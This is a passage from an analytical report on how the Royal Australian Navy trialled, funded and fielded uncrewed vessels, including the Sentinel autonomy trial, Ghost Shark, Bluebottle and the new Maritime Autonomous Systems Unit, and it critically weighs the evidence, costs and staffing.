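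The strategy planned four Autonomous Warrior events a year, replacing one every two years. By 2022 the Navy promised "at least one major" event a year. The two promises are compatible because many smaller activities would carry the same name, and the 2021 series did combine workshops, scientific trials, industry demonstrations and live operations. The public record shows one large exercise a year from 2022 to 2024, which meets the later promise. It doesn't show four events a year, although closed workshops would leave little public trace.

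### The Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial

The best-documented trial began after the Navy published its strategy, when the shipbuilder Austal made the government an unsolicited offer to convert one of the Armidale-class patrol boats that the Navy was retiring (Rahmat, 2024, *Australia progresses autonomous patrol boat project*). Austal had built all 14 boats of the class. It worked on the proposal with WIN and Trusted Autonomous Systems, a government-backed research centre, and brought in the software company Greenroom Robotics. The Navy handed over the former HMAS Maitland in June 2022, only a month after it launched the Campaign Plan, so the Discovery Wave can hardly have selected the project, although the procedure did allow unsolicited proposals.

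Austal removed the boat's guns and renamed it Sentinel. At 57 metres, it was the largest vessel yet operated remotely and autonomously in Australia. Greenroom's navigation software, GAMA, chose a route and steered around obstacles by combining radar and camera data with the positions that other ships broadcast by radio. Austal's software monitored the machinery and sent readings such as engine temperatures to GAMA, which could then adjust the speed. The team wanted to learn how long a ship's machinery can run without attention, how regulators might certify a boat like this, and which lessons could reduce the workload on crewed ships, according to Naval News' *Austal Completes Sea Trials for Royal Australian Navy's Patrol Boat Autonomy Trial*.

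Sea trials started in October 2023 and ended with an endurance run from 16 to 19 April 2024. Sentinel travelled 705 nautical miles along the coast of Western Australia, from Cape Naturaliste to the north of Geraldton and back. Greenroom reported in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Greenroom Robotics* that its software had managed 95% of the voyage and that the people on board had not needed to intervene. Ocean News' *Greenroom Brings Mission-Ready MUSV Autonomy to Sea-Air-Space* reports 148 collision-avoidance manoeuvres, or about one every five nautical miles.

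This is good evidence that the software can navigate a full-sized naval vessel along a coast for days. However, the figures come from Greenroom, which sells the software. If the 95% refers to distance, something other than GAMA handled about 35 nautical miles, and Greenroom did not explain why. The 148 manoeuvres would be stronger evidence if Greenroom had also published how close the other vessels came, how many manoeuvres were unnecessary and whether each followed the collision regulations.

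The trial offers weaker support for Greenroom's argument about cost. The company said that an Armidale-class boat needs 21 to 29 people, whose salaries exceed A$1 million a year, and that its software greatly reduces this expense. But besides steering, a patrol crew boards suspicious vessels and repairs whatever breaks. Sentinel also carried people throughout its sea trials in case something went wrong. This was a sensible precaution on a first attempt, but it means the trials didn't show how the boat would cope with a fault such as a blocked fuel filter with nobody aboard.

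Janes reported that Austal and Greenroom later partnered to develop the systems further, possibly for use in future optionally crewed naval vessels. Turner praised the technology and the collaboration. The Navy has not published its own assessment of the trial.

### Maritime Big Play

From 2024 the largest trials were part of Maritime Big Play, a series that the AUKUS countries run under Pillar II, the part of their partnership that covers advanced technology other than nuclear-powered submarines. The first Maritime Big Play trial held in Australia was also the 2024 Autonomous Warrior exercise. Hundreds of people took part at Jervis Bay, according to Defence Ministers' *AUKUS Pillar II in action at Exercise Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024). Majumdar reported that the 30 systems included Ghost Shark.

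Accounts of the Maritime Big Play exercise describe it differently. Australian ministers called it a demonstration. Defence Connect's *AUKUS partners test uncrewed maritime systems during Maritime Big Play trials* calls it an "Operational Experimentation activity" led by the Royal Australian Navy. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024) reported three weeks of successful tests, and DefenseScoop's *U.S. flaunts diverse drones, high-altitude balloons and more at AUKUS event* (2024) described a "multi-day demo and technology showcase" with Japanese observers. Each description may be accurate for some part of the exercise. However, the reported success is hard to interpret without knowing the standard the systems had to meet, and EX2 describes the whole series as classified.

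The later exercises had more specific aims. During Talisman Sabre, a much larger Australian-American exercise in mid-2025, the partners used underwater sound signals to give tasks to an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Japan took part for the first time. Operators at Jervis Bay also controlled a British extra-large underwater vehicle in the United Kingdom, then handed control back to a British team, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems* (2025). The handover shows that the control link can work across the world, but it is weaker evidence that the link would work in battle, when an enemy would be trying to break it.

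Another Australian-led exercise began on the east coast in late 2025. More than 200 people tried about 30 systems, and companies adapted their equipment during the exercise, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) announced. Participants hit a distant target with an OWL-B, an Australian flying munition that destroys itself in the attack, and tested new payloads on the underwater vehicle Speartooth. Hitting a target is a clearer result than most of these exercises have produced, although the Department did not give the range or the number of attempts.

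Two companies came to that exercise by winning an electronic-warfare competition rather than through the Discovery Wave. The competition was run through the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA), which Defence set up in 2023 to turn new technology into military equipment quickly. The Department's announcement quotes the head of ASCA and the acting head of Defence's AUKUS technology office, but does not mention WIN. The branch may have helped, but there is no public basis for crediting it with the exercise.

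In October 2026 the series moved to California. Defence Ministers announced that some of the new payloads for Ghost Shark, Speartooth and Bluebottle would be included in Maritime Big Play Pacific, in San Diego. Later that week, Singsit (2026) reported in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* that the three countries were testing crewed and autonomous systems together off the coast.

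## How did uncrewed vessels get from prototype to fleet?

After an exercise shows that a vessel is worth having, the Navy still has to fund it, satisfy itself that it is safe and train people to run it, which can take years. The Campaign Plan's shortcut was the combat-ready prototype, an experimental system tested and documented well enough for a commander to use in an emergency before it formally enters service.

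### Combat-ready prototypes

Defence normally buys equipment in four phases. It decides what it needs, reduces the risks and sets requirements, acquires the equipment, and operates it until disposal. A project must pass decision points called gates, which require documents such as a business case and a performance specification. This process protects the Navy from bad purchases, but the technology can change before a project gets through the gates.

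The Royal Australian Navy wanted prototypes to grow in three stages. Suppose it needs uncrewed boats to watch a strait. One boat that can detect and report passing ships is a "minimum viable product". If watching the whole strait takes four boats, those four are a "minimum viable capability". Because boats break down, the Navy might need ten to keep four on station month after month, and those ten would be the "operational capability". A prototype could also be a piece of software or a control system for existing vessels.

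Testers record what the prototype can do, rather than which formal requirements it fails. The Navy also writes a short version of its usual operating plan, covering the vessel's roles, the waters and threats it will probably face, and whether sailors will repair or discard broken units. In an emergency, a "battle-worthiness assessment" sets out the risks for the commander. For example, if a boat has performed well in moderate seas but is untested in a cyclone, the commander can keep it out of bad weather, or send it anyway if having no boat would be worse.

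This approach suits uncrewed vessels because an early failure puts fewer sailors in danger. But it needs good evidence, and an experiment in a quiet bay may reveal little about how a vessel will handle jamming or a heavy swell. The approach also postpones the ordinary process without replacing it, because a fleet the Navy intends to keep still needs a budget, spare parts and trained people.

### From the Defence Innovation Hub to ASCA

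Prototypes cost money before any project has a budget for them. In 2022 two Defence schemes could help, the Defence Innovation Hub and the Next Generation Technologies Fund. The Fund supported research into technologies generally more than ten years away. Neither scheme paid for a fleet, so a company could build a successful prototype that nobody had planned to buy.

ASCA took over the Hub's role in 2023, with A$748 million in funding over four years, according to Defence Connect's *ASCA opens for business*. Its interim head was Emily Hilder, who had helped launch the Campaign Plan the year before. ASCA's missions must address Defence's highest priorities and have an identified path into service, according to Defence Ministers' *First Autonomous Undersea Vehicle ‘Ghost Shark’ Prototype Ready* (2024).

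The second condition makes Defence think about the eventual buyer before it pays for development, but it doesn't guarantee a purchase. SEA 1905, for example, was the obvious path into service for new minehunting equipment until Defence stopped it. The move from the Hub to ASCA also probably reduced the branch's influence. WIN's director general had sat on the Hub's investment board, whereas ASCA selects missions from Defence-wide priorities. There appears to be no public record of the branch holding a similar seat at ASCA.

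ASCA outlasted a change of strategy in 2026, though its original four years of funding should end in 2027. The government launched a new ten-year strategy for defence innovation, science and technology on 4 August 2026, and Defence Ministers' *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists autonomous systems and undersea warfare among its six priorities. Professor Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, called the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution" at a press conference (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The ministers' announcement does not mention ASCA, but according to ASCA's *Australian Defence Science, Technology and Research (ADSTAR) Summit 2026* (2026), it was to have a prominent role at the summit where the launch took place. In October, Defence Ministers named ASCA as a partner in developing payloads for the Navy's uncrewed vessels.

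Defence's purchasing organisation changed more. On 1 July 2026, Defence combined its three acquisition groups, including the one for naval shipbuilding, into a Defence Delivery Group. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence + Industry Conference (D+I) 2026* (2026) describes this as an interim step, so companies with a promising prototype may face another reorganisation before they get an order.

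### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark started before ASCA existed. In 2022 Defence and Anduril Australia, the local arm of an American defence technology company, agreed to share the cost of three prototypes. The Australian Department of Defence (2022) credited the Next Generation Technologies Fund with making the collaboration possible. Defence scientists, naval personnel and Anduril's engineers worked together, using the American-made Dive-LD vehicle as their test bed. The fund's work was generally aimed more than a decade ahead, but the first Ghost Shark was ready in April 2024, 16 months after the partners revealed its name.

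The government then made the project ASCA's "Mission Zero". ASCA calls the three vehicles combat-ready prototypes, so Ghost Shark is, at least in name, the clearest public example of the Campaign Plan's idea. *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (Willett, 2026) reports that the second and third vehicles arrived before June 2025. *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening* (Defence Ministers, 2025) states that all three arrived on budget and ahead of schedule.

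In September 2025 the government announced a five-year, A$1.7 billion contract with Anduril. It covers a fleet of Ghost Sharks and their maintenance and further development, according to DSTG's *Fleet of Ghost Sharks set to patrol our waters* (2025). Anduril opened its Sydney factory on 31 October with the first production vehicle already built. In Defence Ministers' *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, put the time from signing the contract to the first delivery at three months, although the Navy was not due to receive the vehicle until January 2026.

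Five months would be very fast for a defence project, but this one had started earlier. By August 2024, Defence and Anduril had jointly put A$140 million into the programme, and that month they added A$20.1 million to build up suppliers and prepare for production. Under an early works agreement, Anduril would build the factory before it had an order for a fleet. This saved time, but the company risked having a factory and no Australian customer.

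The size of the fleet is secret. Conroy put the initial order "in the dozens". If that means 24 vehicles, the contract works out at about A$71 million each, including maintenance and development, and a larger order would lower the average. *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026) relays a Defense News report that the Navy received the first Ghost Shark for testing and acceptance in early 2026. By October, Conroy said they were reaching the Navy "at an increasing rate", which doesn't establish how many had arrived.

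The payloads that ministers unveiled that month include supply caches, sea mines and uncrewed aircraft. Ghost Fleet Journal reports that a Ghost Shark could carry 12 of the mines on display, which makes it more urgent to settle the rules on human control. It also warns that a delivered vehicle may not be available for operations, because each mission needs a working payload and people who know how to prepare it. The Ghost Shark prototypes completed the first of the Navy's three stages, but no public evidence shows whether the Navy yet has enough vehicles, payloads and support teams for the second.

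#### Who deserves the credit?

DSTG and the Navy developed Ghost Shark with Anduril, which also shared the cost and built the vehicles. ASCA adopted the project only when the first prototype was ready, and its main contribution was moving it from prototypes to production. The older schemes had relied on others to fund that step. David Goodrich, who spoke for Anduril at the factory opening, said the partnership with DSTG, the Navy and ASCA had helped the company understand which missions mattered to Australia.

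Official accounts of the project credit "Navy" as a whole rather than WIN specifically. The service's spokesman on the project in 2022 was Rear Admiral Quinn, who oversaw the branch among many other responsibilities. Commodore Kavanagh, then the branch's head, also discussed the vehicle with reporters that year. The branch was probably involved, but these accounts do not show what it decided or paid for.

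### Bluebottle and Speartooth

The Bluebottle took a slower route, with its Sydney manufacturer, Ocius, working with the Navy for ten years before winning a large order. Its first Defence funding came through the Hub. The vessel runs on sun, wind and waves, so it needs no fuel. It patrols at up to about six knots and can tow a sonar array to listen for submarines. In Defence Ministers' *Press Conference, Canberra* (2026), Conroy put the average deployment at about 75 days and said that some had exceeded six months.

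In March 2026 the government ordered 40 more Bluebottles for A$176 million, an average of A$4.4 million each, which will bring the fleet to 55 (Defence Ministers, *Albanese Government invests $176 million in new fleet of Australian-made uncrewed vessels*, 2026). The press conference transcript gives the price as A$126 million, probably in error. Bluebottles were already patrolling off north-western Australia under Operation Resolute, the military's contribution to border protection, and the Chief of Navy, Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, said they had kept working through cyclones.

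The Navy had a good idea of what it was buying when it ordered the Bluebottles. The government committed A$1.7 billion to Ghost Shark before the first production vehicle had finished its acceptance tests, although three prototypes had given the Navy some experience. The Bluebottle order was safer, but if every vessel took ten years, as the Bluebottle did, the Navy would miss its aim of developing and deploying new systems quickly. Bluebottles were also easier to test gradually, because even a few surveillance boats are useful in peacetime.

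However, a six-knot boat cannot chase a smuggler. Robert Dane, the head of Ocius, described how Bluebottles detect an unidentified vessel and alert a crewed ship or aircraft, which then intervenes. More Bluebottles should help the Navy use its patrol boats better but won't replace them.

There is less public information about Speartooth, a large underwater vehicle also developed in Australia. Ministers included it in the October 2026 payload announcement without giving a fleet size or price. This shows continued investment, but not whether the Navy has more than a few of the vehicles.

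### The Maritime Autonomous Systems Unit

In April 2026 the Navy formally named the unit that will operate all three types, the Maritime Autonomous Systems Unit (MASU). It created MASU through Project SEA 1200 to speed up the development and use of autonomous vessels, mainly for long-range surveillance and strike (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). MASU has a control centre and a deployable team, which should allow it to launch and direct vehicles from any wharf. Its commander, Chris Forward, said the unit was still working to bring the vessels into the fleet rapidly.

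MASU is also the Navy's focal point for experiments, doctrine, training, and test and evaluation of maritime uncrewed systems, as part of the Navy's contribution to AUKUS. Under the Campaign Plan, WIN led the experiments and the Maritime Warfare Centre led formal testing. Bringing this work closer to the operators makes sense because a sailor who finds on patrol that a sonar cable tangles in a strong current can investigate the problem in the next experiment and add the lesson to the instructions for other crews.

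A unit under pressure to get its vessels into service may judge them too kindly. The Maritime Warfare Centre could provide an independent check, but the announcement does not explain how the unit and the centre will divide the testing.

### Does the Warfare Innovation branch still exist?

WIN existed in September 2024, when the Australian Department of Defence's *Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage* (2024) listed it among Defence's innovation teams. In 2025 and 2026, an officer with the title Director General Maritime Integrated Capabilities spoke publicly for this field. The new title alone doesn't show whether the Navy had renamed the branch, merged it into a larger one or kept it under a different spokesperson.

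MASU's responsibility for experiments is stronger evidence that some of the branch's work has moved. But MASU is an operating unit. WIN was a headquarters branch that also advised on future projects and dealt with companies, and somebody at headquarters still has to do those jobs. Defence consolidated its capability development functions in July 2026, which could have changed the branch again.

### Are the orders large enough?

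In December 2025 ASPI called on Defence to update its joint and service documents on autonomous systems, ideally every two years alongside the national defence strategy. It also called for a single concept for autonomous warfare across the armed forces. The Navy's public documents do need updating, since the newer one dates from 2022. The August 2026 innovation strategy sets research priorities for the whole of Defence, so it cannot serve as an up-to-date naval plan.

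ASPI also recommended rapid acquisition and continuous modernisation at scale, citing Ukraine's innovation hub, Brave1, as an example. The recommendation reflects a familiar complaint that Defence spends too much of its money on a few complex platforms. The 2026 orders partly address this, as fifty-five Bluebottles and dozens of Ghost Sharks would be a large uncrewed force for a navy of Australia's size. The government plans to invest up to A$5.8 billion over the decade in autonomous and uncrewed undersea warfare. This includes A$1.7 billion for the Ghost Shark contract, leaving up to A$4.1 billion for payloads and other equipment.

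These vessels are still expensive by Ukrainian standards. In August 2026 Hammond, by then Chief of the Defence Force, cited a Ukrainian attack in which about 117 drones, worth roughly $1,000 each, did about $7 billion of damage to Russia's bomber force. A Bluebottle costs thousands of times as much as one of those drones. Much of the difference is justified, because a cheap, short-range drone cannot watch an ocean for 75 days. But the Navy could not afford to lose Ghost Sharks by the hundred, and a serious design fault could keep the whole fleet in port.

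The running costs are also uncertain. Hammond expected crewed submarines to serve for 30 years but did not expect the first Ghost Shark to last that long. Replacing vehicles sooner fits the Navy's policy of evergreening, but it also means the Navy will have to spend more after the initial A$1.7 billion.

Nuclear-powered submarines compete with uncrewed vessels for money and skilled people. Mine warfare has already lost out to the submarines, but the investment plan suggests that uncrewed undersea vehicles so far have not. The government's April 2024 figure of up to A$7.2 billion was higher than the 2026 figure, but it covered a broader range of subsea and uncrewed equipment, so the difference does not prove a cut.

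Staffing may be the tighter limit. At the 2022 average of four people per platform, 55 Bluebottles would need 220 people. At the Navy's target of one person for every four platforms, they would need 14. Either figure would be higher if its ratio counts only one shift. The Navy has not published MASU's size or current ratio, so outsiders cannot tell whether it can operate the whole fleet at once.
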